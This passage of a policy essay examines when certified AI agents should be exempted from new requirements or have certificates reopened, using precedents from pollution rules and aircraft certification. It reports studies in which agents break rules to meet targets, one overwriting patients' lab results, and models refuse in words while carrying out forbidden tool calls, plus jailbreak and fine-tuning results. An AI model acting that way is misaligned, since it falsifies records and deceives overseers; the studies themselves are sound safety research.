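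In Shavell's numerical example, a company has a safety device that leaves a 7% risk of an accident. A new device costs $20,000 and would cut the risk to 5%. If an accident would cost $700,000, the new device saves an expected $14,000, so the company should keep the old one. If an accident would cost $900,000, the company should buy a better device that costs $22,000 and cuts the risk to 4%, because this saves an expected $27,000. But if removing the old device costs another $8,000, the company should keep it.

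Shavell's model has only two periods, but for a certificate it also matters how long the system will stay in use. Suppose an AI agent has a 10% risk each year of an incident costing $500,000, and a new control cuts that risk to 4%. The control prevents an expected $30,000 of harm a year. Building it into a new agent costs $20,000, so it pays for itself in eight months. Adding it to an existing agent costs $60,000, because the vendor has to rework and retest the agent, so it takes two years to pay for itself. On these figures, a scheme should exempt existing agents that will be retired within two years and require the control in the rest.

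This assumes the exemption does not change the retirement date. A vendor that replaces an exempt agent has to put the control in the new one, so it has a reason to keep the old one longer. If an agent that was due to retire after one year runs for five, the exemption saves $60,000 in refitting and allows $150,000 of expected harm.

Shavell's argument for exemptions applies only to precautions that last. When a company inspects its tanks for leaks, past inspections don't make the next one cheaper, so there is no reason to exempt it from a rule that requires more of them. By the same logic, if AIUC required monthly tests of agents instead of quarterly ones, nobody should get an exemption. But trained staff and record-keeping systems do last, so changing paperwork requirements can waste more past effort than it seems to.

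Shavell also replies to Kaplow. If companies pay for all the harm they cause, they will correctly weigh the cost of refitting, and an exemption would only weaken their incentives. If a regulator prescribes the precautions, companies have no choice to make and so nothing to anticipate. In a footnote, Shavell accepts that real regulation leaves some behaviour uncontrolled. AI certification leaves a great deal uncontrolled, because requirements such as AIUC-1's B006, on agents' scope, let vendors make many of the decisions about how to comply. Kaplow's objection therefore still largely applies here.

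### Old power plants under the US Clean Air Act

In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a programme that requires new or substantially modified plants to install costly pollution controls. For a new coal boiler this effectively meant a scrubber to remove sulphur dioxide. Congress exempted existing plants. According to Hsu (2006), supporters of the exemption argued that a sudden change in the rules would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that controls were much cheaper to install during construction.

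Legislators expected the exemption to become irrelevant as old plants closed. One senator thought most coal plants over 20 years old would shut within 5 to 20 years. But *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found that over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

That figure doesn't show that the exemption kept them open, because coal boilers can last a long time anyway. To isolate the exemption's effect, Bialek and colleagues followed 1,238 boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017. They counted a boiler as retired if its owner's federal filings listed it as retired or no longer included it, which gave 542 retirements. Exempt boilers were older and had retired more often, which would have skewed a simple comparison, so the researchers adjusted for age, size, location, type of owner, state sulphur rules and the price of emission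 permits.

The published version of *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) reports that an exempt boiler's chance of retiring in a given year was 2.4 percentage points lower, a reduction of 60%. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year. The paper estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year.

The survival result depends on how well the adjustments work. In the 2022 version, the researchers tried comparing only boilers that started up between 1975 and 1988, which were more alike, but too few of these had retired to measure survival. The damage estimate is much less certain. The 2022 version put it at up to $65 billion for 1998 alone, even though it estimated smaller effects on retirement and running hours than the final version did.

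Earlier researchers used cruder measures. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reviews most of this work, and Bialek and colleagues add a study of printing and paint:

| What researchers studied | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in power plants | Compared it with state spending on air quality agencies | Stricter regulation went with less new building and later retirement |
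| Age of power plants, 1969–1983 | Used the same measure of regulation | Regulation made plants over 22% older, but age mostly had no significant effect on emissions |
| Chemical and other factories, 1963–1992 | Tracked openings and survival | Fewer new plants opened, and exempt chemical plants survived longer |
| Commercial printing and paint factories | Compared the ages of facilities | No significant effect |
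| Cars under the stricter 1981 standards | Estimated effects on sales and scrapping | New car sales fell 2–5%; carbon monoxide rose about 1% over four years, then fell |

Most of the studies found that stricter rules for new plants kept old ones in use, but the findings are less consistent on whether this increased pollution. To explain the second result in the table, Stavins suggests that older plants may not have been much dirtier than newer ones, because power plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s. State spending is also a poor measure of an exemption, because it reflects how strict a state was in general.

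Stavins expects exemptions for older products to do the most harm where equipment naturally lasts a long time, newer models are much cleaner and old equipment gets dirtier with age. The first condition fits AI agents less well than power plants, since few agents will run for forty years. The second may apply more strongly to agents if newer ones resist attacks much better than older ones.

The exemption also affected how owners maintained their plants. They could lose it by making a major modification that increased emissions but not by doing routine maintenance, and the line between the two was unclear. Stavins argues that owners had reason to put off even upgrades that would have made plants more efficient. Some spent heavily to keep old equipment running. According to court documents cited by Bialek and colleagues, Duke Energy replaced or redesigned parts of old boilers between 1988 and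 2000, at several times the original cost of the generating unit.

Nash and Revesz (2007) argue in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness doesn't justify them. Shavell defends exemptions in principle but agrees that the one for old plants lasted too long. Old plants became more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improved, so the case for exempting them weakened every year. Shavell proposes setting time limits on such exemptions or requiring owners to present evidence for continuing them.

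### How aircraft keep their original requirements

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design with a *type certificate*. Under section 21.17 of its regulations, a new design generally has to meet the requirements in force on the day the manufacturer applies. This lets engineers work to the same requirements for years.

An application to certify a large airliner stays open for five years, and one for most other aircraft stays open for three. A manufacturer that needs longer can get an extension, but it must then meet the requirements in force on a later date. An airliner's general requirements can therefore be up to five years old, but no older, when the FAA issues the type certificate. The certificate normally doesn't expire, and the manufacturer can keep building the design.

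Under Section 21.101, the *changed product rule*, a changed version of an aircraft must meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. Older requirements can still apply if the change is not significant, if they cover parts that the change does not affect, or if meeting the newer ones would add little safety or be impractical. If the changes are extensive enough, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

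Older designs can still face new requirements. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, which is mandatory for every affected aircraft in service. Manufacturers can therefore go decades without meeting general improvements in the rules, but they have to fix specific dangers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2012, Boeing applied to add the MAX, which had larger engines, to the same type certificate, and the FAA approved it in 2017. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The first two safety issues in the FAA (2021) review were that MCAS relied on a single sensor and could reset and repeat its commands.

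Regulators from several countries examined the 737 MAX's certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), and many of their criticisms were unrelated to the age of the requirements. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess properly how Boeing proposed to certify it, and Boeing staff who did certification work for the FAA faced "undue pressures". Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) adds that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately on the system.

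The regulators also criticised the changed product rule, though they found that Boeing and the FAA had followed it. The process worked for judging changes one at a time, but it did not adequately address their combined effect, how systems interacted or how pilots would respond. The regulators recommended assessing each change in the context of the whole aircraft and its crew. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support newer safety requirements.

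The clearest effect of an exception was on cockpit warnings. By 2012 the FAA had newer requirements for how aircraft alert their crews, but it accepted Boeing's argument that meeting all of them on the MAX would be impractical. The *Final Committee Report* (2020) by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discusses the exception and the alerting system, but blames the crashes mainly on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its management and weak oversight by the FAA. A better alerting system might have helped the pilots, who faced several warnings at once, but the reviews do not establish that it would have prevented either crash, so it would be wrong to say that the exemption caused them.

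In November 2020 the FAA used an airworthiness directive to require a redesign of MCAS and other fixes on every MAX before it could fly passengers again. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which told the FAA to re-examine the changed product rule. The FAA chartered the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee in April 2024, and its members were still voting on advice in July 2026, according to the committee's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026), which includes examples of changes that should and should not count as significant.

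The same law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Two versions of the MAX were not ready in time, so Congress exempted them but required safety improvements on all MAX aircraft. Airlines must install these on planes already in service within three years of the FAA certifying the MAX 10, so any delay in certifying that version also delays the deadline for improving older planes.

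### The case for exempting certified AI systems

The first AI vendors to seek a certificate take a risk by paying for an assessment before buyers ask for one, and their experience helps the scheme improve its requirements. If every revision applies to them immediately, they pay again for each one, while a vendor that waited pays once for the improved version. This gives other vendors a reason to delay certification.

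Certification is also mostly voluntary. One drawback of exemptions, according to Shavell, is that companies may enter a harmful activity early to secure the easier rules. In certification, an exemption may instead encourage companies to join the scheme, which should reduce harm. Suppose that the existing requirements prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year for each agent, and a new one prevents another $30,000. Enforcing the new requirement at once gains $30,000 for each agent that stays in the scheme and loses up to $100,000 for each that leaves. If more than about 23% leave, enforcement does more harm than good. The true threshold is probably higher, since vendors that leave would keep many of their safeguards, but even the people running a strict scheme should want to know how many vendors they would lose.

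An audit firm that returns to fifty certified vendors after each release also has less time for vendors that nobody has assessed, where it would probably find more serious problems. The EU's shortage of medical device certifiers shows how severe a lack of auditors' time can become. Exempting low-risk changes would give auditors more time for unassessed vendors.

These arguments also suit companies that only want protection from competitors. Stavins notes that existing companies often favour strict rules for newcomers because the extra cost keeps rivals out. Vendors that already hold certificates and help write AIUC-1 could benefit similarly, so the scheme's operators should be wary if most requests for exemptions come from them. An exemption may be fair to early adopters but unfair to a startup that must meet stricter requirements to sell the same product.

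### Software that a vendor can update in days

Much of the economic case for exemptions comes from the cost of altering physical equipment. A company that changes its boilers has to shut down and partly rebuild each one. But a vendor that limits which tools an AI agent may use can often write the change once and send it to every customer that week. If the control in the earlier example cost $5,000 to add instead of $60,000, it would pay for itself in two months, and hardly any agent would warrant an exemption.

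Some software requirements take more work to meet. A hospital may need months to check that an updated system still works with its other equipment. If a new requirement demands consent for training data, a vendor may have to contact thousands of people or retrain its model. Even when the change is quick, an auditor has to check it. A scheme could therefore base exemptions on how much work each requirement takes to meet rather than on the age of the agent. For example, a vendor exempted from the consent rule would still have to limit its agent's tools, because that takes less work.

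Exemptions that end when a product changes are especially risky for software, because a vendor that stops updating an agent to keep its exemption may leave known security flaws open. That is more serious than the efficiency lost when an owner postpones work on a boiler. A scheme should let vendors fix known security flaws without losing an exemption and, as in aviation, exempt nobody from urgent fixes.

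### Permanent and fixed-term exemptions

The earlier example can also show what an end date is worth. The total cost in the table is the cost of refitting plus the expected harm that the new control would have prevented:

| Rule for existing agents | Agent due to retire in one year | Agent that would stay in use for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Add the control now | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Permanent exemption | $30,000 if it retires on time | $150,000 |
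| One-year exemption | $30,000 | $90,000, or $55,000 if waiting cuts the refit to $25,000 |

For the agent that is about to retire, the one-year exemption costs the same as a permanent one, and it prevents the vendor from keeping that agent for another four years. For the agent with a long life, waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the refit at least $30,000 cheaper. Shavell explains how waiting can lower the cost. A factory that has already stopped production to renovate can replace a safety device without stopping again. Similarly, a vendor already rebuilding its agent can add a control for much less than it would cost separately.

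A fixed term also answers part of Kaplow's objection, since a vendor that knows when its exemption ends has a reason to plan for the new requirement. But vendors have to believe the date will hold, or they will wait for a postponement like the one for medical devices in the EU.

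## When a change to the AI system itself should reopen its certificate

Exemptions for older products usually end when the product changes, so someone has to decide which changes count. This question comes up far more often for certified AI systems, because within one quarter a vendor may replace an agent's underlying model, train it further, rewrite the agent's instructions and connect it to a new tool.

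Any of these can change how the agent behaves. Suppose an auditor finds that an agent sometimes uses passwords or files it was never given, and the vendor then moves it to a newer model that does so far less often. The auditor's results would be weak evidence of how the upgraded agent behaves, even though it had become safer.

### Replacing the model

Upgrades don't always help. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents 40 tasks in which breaking a rule would help them reach a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30, and one model overwrote the lab results of 25 others so that they would qualify. Other AI models judged each run, and the researchers counted it as misaligned if the median judge saw an intentional violation.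 They tested an older and a newer model from each of nine product families:

| Family | Versions | Misaligned runs, older | Misaligned runs, newer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
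| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance would produce. Each model had about 80 runs. If two versions were equally safe and each broke the rules in 30% of runs, their measured rates could still differ by up to 14 points by chance. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 650 runs per version. Li and colleagues reduced the noise somewhat by giving both versions the same tasks, but a scheme that reopened certificates whenever a result got five points worse would need a much larger test than theirs.

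Results for coding agents are more encouraging. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared two generations of the Qwen model on 812 combinations of a task and the software around the model. In 310 of these, the older model caused harm at least once in four runs and the newer one never did. The reverse happened in five. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the counts were 227 and seven.

A vendor that checks an upgrade by replaying attacks that worked on the old model can be misled. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), researchers searched for new attacks on each of four generations of Google's Gemma. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Attacks developed against one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, so replaying old attacks would have made Gemma 3 look safe. The researchers ran each search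 only three times and treat the ranking as tentative.

### Further training, new instructions and new tools

Vendors often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. In *SafeTune* (2026), researchers did this with harmless data on four small models and measured how often each one still refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. Refusals fell for 15 of the 16 fine-tuned models. The table shows the change in percentage points for the three kinds of data that they tried on every model:

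| Model | Refusal rate before | After maths data | After code data | After general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 |

Code training barely affected Qwen but removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals. Medical training also had mixed effects in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), where it made the UltraMedical models safer and three other medical families less safe. A scheme therefore can't list safe and unsafe kinds of fine-tuning in advance, so someone has to test each model.

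Instructions are much easier to change than training. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that had tools for reading sensitive records, in settings such as drug trials and finance, by trying to talk them into misusing the tools. Each scenario was run with neutral instructions, with instructions to check that every action was authorised, and with instructions to call tools proactively. Across 17,420 results, changing the instructions shifted the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. Even with the cautious instructions, there were 219 cases in which a model refused the request in words but carried it out through tool calls.

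Adding a single sentence to a model's instructions can be enough to justify reopening its certificate. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models 100 scenarios and added a line to their instructions asking them to stay consistent with their earlier behaviour in the scenario. Several leading models that had almost never chosen unsafe actions then chose them 91% to 98% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate changed by only 14 percentage points.

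New tools have similarly uneven effects. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, both alone and inside five harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, extra instructions and several steps to finish a task. Alone, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the direct requests. The rate rose to 72% inside the DrugAgent harness but did not change inside STELLA. GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, did no worse on direct requests in any harness than it did alone. But when an attacker rephrased each request after seeing the model's reply, GPT-6-Luna's rate of harmful answers rose from 2% alone to between 8% and 30% in the harnesses. Lee and colleagues do not know which part of a harness causes the change, and they relied on an AI model rather than chemists to judge the answers.

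On average, some additions to a model barely affect its safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models used directly and in three common set-ups. Two of the set-ups lowered safety scores by less than one point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered them by 7.3 points, but its effect varied widely between models. On a test of whether models flatter users instead of correcting them, it made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

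### Score changes that come from the test

Part of that 7.3-point drop came from the test itself, because most of the copies never received the answer options when the set-up split a multiple-choice question. Gringras found that asking the same questions in open form instead of multiple choice moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than many of the model upgrades did in Li and colleagues' table.

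The grader can change too. Many schemes and researchers use AI models to score answers because people are too slow. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five updates to AI graders of student essays, and every update made the grader noticeably stricter or more lenient. If a scheme's grader changed between February and May, an unchanged agent could pass in February and fail in May.

The choice of test can also affect whether a change looks good or bad. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that one Llama model fine-tuned on maths problems looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) had already reported surprising variation in safety results after trivial changes to the training set-up.

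An assessor can deal with most of this by running the old and new versions side by side on the same questions with the same grader, instead of comparing a new score with one from last year's report. The vendor would have to keep the certified version available, which is easy for a prompt but may be impossible for a model the supplier has retired.

### Certificates that lapse when their assumptions fail

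*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes *live certification* for companies that build the most advanced models. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would automatically drop to a lower status until an auditor reviewed the change.

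Auditors would also examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review new releases and incidents when they happen, and use software to monitor settings and behaviour continuously. For AIUC-1, this would mean checking password storage at the annual audit, as now, but testing an agent as soon as its vendor replaced the model instead of waiting for the next quarterly test.

Live certification still needs a definition of a material change. Financial auditors have accepted thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues concede that for AI there is "not yet consensus on what should trigger re-certification". The experiments help explain why, since they show that neither the size nor the type of a change is a good guide to its effect. A one-sentence edit to the instructions made some models far less safe, while most of the model upgrades that Li and colleagues tested made no difference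 they could distinguish from chance. Two co-authors of the live certification proposal work at AIUC, whose scheme could most easily adopt it.

Buyers would also need to see when a certificate's status changed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) suggests digitally signed certificates that software can look up, with a public record of any suspension after a serious incident, drift in the model's behaviour or a change in the rules. A bank's purchasing system could then check a vendor's certificate every morning. Someone would still have to decide how much drift justifies a suspension.

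A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, could help an auditor see what a change affects. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, which link each claim to its evidence through explicit reasoning. For example, a vendor might claim that its agent never shows one customer another customer's records, argue that a separate server blocks such requests, and cite a test of the server. If the vendor replaces the server, anyone can follow the links from the old test to the claim it no longer supports. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose software that updates the case after every new design or test. They point out that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, whereas an AI application may depend on a supplier's model, whose changes the application's owner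 does not control.

### Grading a change with the R-BED register

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, turns such links into a procedure. For each piece of evidence, the system's owner records in a register which components it depends on, such as the model, the prompt or a tool, and whether each dependence is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, someone grades the change as a patch, minor or major. A table then gives the effect on the evidence:

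| Size of the change | If the dependence is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

*Review* means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked *retest* can support the existing approval until a deadline, but not an expansion of what the system may do. *Invalid* evidence supports nothing, and the claim that rested on it becomes unresolved again. If the owner has declared no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so an owner can't avoid retests by leaving the register blank.

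Srivastava's example is an invented agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. A server outside the model rejects any refund above a limit, and another rule on the server stops the agent from opening other customers' accounts. The vendor has four pieces of evidence, which respond differently to a change of prompt and a change of model:

| Evidence | Prompt patch | Minor model update | Major model change |
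|---|---|---|---|
| 60 forced attempts at an over-limit refund, none completed | No effect | Retest | Invalid |
| 60 forced attempts to see another customer's data, none successful | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Monitoring drill | No effect | No effect | Review |
| Drill on how fast staff notice a problem | No effect | No effect | No effect |

After a major model change, the vendor can no longer claim that the server stops over-limit refunds, and whoever approved the agent has to reconsider. To restore the claim, the vendor reruns the 60 refund attempts but doesn't have to repeat the staff drill. If all the attempts fail, the true success rate is very probably below 6%, which meets the 10% limit that Srivastava sets for a small pilot. A limit of 0.1% would need 2,995 attempts without a success, so the amount of retesting depends heavily on how strict the requirement is.

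The prompt column is less reassuring. The refund evidence has a relevant dependence on the prompt, so a minor rewrite would require a review and a major one a retest. But a vendor that judged edits by their length would class one added sentence, such as the one in *History Anchors*, as a patch, and all the evidence would stay in place under the register.

It would be safer to grade a change by its effect on behaviour. In *RADE* (2026), researchers define a simple measure for this, the probability that two versions of a system respond differently to the same request:

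D = Pr[*g*(old version, *x*) ≠ *g*(new version, *x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g* is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If a vendor runs 1,000 saved requests through both versions and 40 outcomes differ, D is 4%. Of those 40, 30 might be new refusals and ten might be requests that the old version refused and the new one answers. A reviewer should read those ten, even though the higher overall refusal rate looks like an improvement. D misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so the vendor also has to score the answers.

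The ratings in the register involve judgement too. The refund evidence is rated as critically dependent on the model, which is a little odd because the server rejects large refunds whatever the model does. If the vendor had rated this dependence as peripheral, a major model change would have required only a review. Srivastava calls the ratings illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real system. Still, the register requires the vendor to make these judgements when the certificate is issued, while an assessor is there to question them and before the vendor has an upgrade it wants to release.

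The register also gives vendors a reason to put safeguards outside the model, because evidence about such safeguards can stay valid through more upgrades. Cartagena and Teixeira's results support this design. When they added software that blocked forbidden tool calls, all six models leaked less private data, although the models attempted the calls just as often.

### Changes approved in advance

If a vendor knows how it will update its system, an assessor can rule on the update before it happens. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for AI medical devices through a *predetermined change control plan*. Normally, a maker that significantly changes a device has to submit it for review again. In a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what results the device must achieve, and assesses the risks. The FDA reviews the plan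 with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, considers these plans the closest that regulators in any sector have come to writing into an approval the conditions under which it stops being valid. Zietsman gives no figures on how many makers have used a plan or how their devices performed afterwards. The most useful figure would be how often planned changes failed their own tests. If almost none did, the tests might be too easy.

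An AI certification scheme could copy the basic arrangement. A vendor might plan to move to each new model from the same supplier as long as the rate of rule-breaking in a fixed test rose by no more than five percentage points. Under such a plan, the Claude Opus upgrade in Li and colleagues' table would have gone ahead, and the Grok and GPT upgrades would have needed a new assessment. With only 80 runs, though, the test could miss small real increases or fail harmless upgrades by chance, so the assessor would have to approve the size of the test as well as the limit.

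The FDA's review also avoids a gap in the EU's rules. There, a provider that assesses itself can keep a change from counting as a substantial modification by planning it in advance, without outside approval. Advance approval can't cover changes that nobody foresaw, such as a new kind of tool, so those would still need a trigger for reopening the certificate.

### Many small changes

A vendor could stay under any threshold by changing its system a little at a time. Srivastava admits that the R-BED register does not model this. If a scheme reopened certificates only when an update changed more than 5% of outcomes, a vendor could make ten updates that each changed 2%, and up to 20% of outcomes could differ from the certified version without triggering a review. The measure in *RADE* has the same weakness because it compares each version only with the previous one.

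One solution is to compare each new version with the one the assessor tested, as well as with the previous version. If the effects of the ten updates added up, this would catch the change at the third or fourth. Vendors could fairly object that a system that has improved all year will also differ a lot from the certified one. To address this, a scheme can count only outcomes that got worse on safety tests, and make the latest version the new baseline after each annual audit. Srivastava suggests a similar approach, in which each organisation sets its own limit on cumulative change.

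Vendors should also keep the results for every release, because comparing a new version only with the certified one can miss a decline between the two. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) studied how secure the code written by successive AI models was. Three model families had improved between their first and newest versions but had become worse in between, and customers would have been using those worse versions.

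A vendor could also tune its agent to a fixed set of tests. *RADE* recommends adding fresh tests to the permanent set, and the Gemma results show why these should include newly developed attacks. AIUC-1 already partly limits how far small changes can accumulate, because someone outside the company tests the agent every quarter.

### Changes the supplier does not announce

Many vendors rent their model from a larger company, which can change it without telling them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers monitored 189 online access points to models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They requested a single word each time and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible words, which shift when the model changes. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the access points. Two providers said they could not share details.

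*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine major model developers disclose. All nine give their models dated or numbered versions, but only five document how a customer can stay on a fixed one. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the nine lets an outsider verify that the model answering requests is the one described in its safety report. Abraham did the scoring alone, and Bucknall then checked the evidence. The figures are based on public information, so they don't cover what the developers do internally.

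The cheapest response is to monitor the supplier for changes to the model. The method used to track the 189 access points costs an estimated 14 cents a year, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes one for customers who have no special access to the model. Such monitoring can show that something changed but not whether the change matters, so an alarm should trigger a rerun of the safety tests, not automatic suspension of the certificate.

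Certificates could also name a fixed model version, and a scheme could treat any move away from it as a change of model. A small vendor that can't force its supplier to give notice of changes may find this rule unfair, but it chose the supplier, and its customers bear the risk if the model changes. The rule would also give vendors a reason to prefer suppliers that offer fixed versions. Offering them is technically possible, because Replicate, which hosts models, labels each one with a fingerprint computed from its contents, so a customer can confirm that the model is identical to the one an assessor tested.

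Contract terms might also stop an assessor from testing the model after a suspected change. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal protection for good-faith testing.

### Holders who judge their own changes

Most triggers for reopening a certificate depend on the vendor to notice a change, judge how significant it is and report it. The vendor knows its system best, but it also pays for any reassessment and may lose sales while it waits. If a scheme asks vendors to report "significant" changes, they will probably report fewer than they should.

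Zietsman describes a useful rule that aviation regulators apply to the software tools engineers use to certify aircraft software. If the tool's environment changes, the company must requalify the tool unless it can show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the company must requalify it and analyse which parts of the old approval remain valid. The company bears the burden of proof, so it can't keep the approval by saying nothing.

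Abraham and Bucknall's proposal removes some of the judgement. Besides triggers based on measured behaviour, it has a component trigger that would require a company to log any change to the system's prompt, filters, tools or routing within a fixed time, however trivial it seemed. The log would not reopen a certificate, but it would give the auditor a complete list of changes to examine, provided the company left none out. The scheme could guard against omissions by recording a fingerprint of the system's configuration at each quarterly test. If the fingerprint had changed and the log was empty, the auditor would know that the company had failed to log a change.

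Auditors could check a random sample of entries instead of every one. If a vendor made 50 changes in a year and wrongly graded five as harmless, an auditor who checked ten at random would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of them. Finding one would justify checking the other 40 at the vendor's expense, which gives the vendor a reason to grade honestly.
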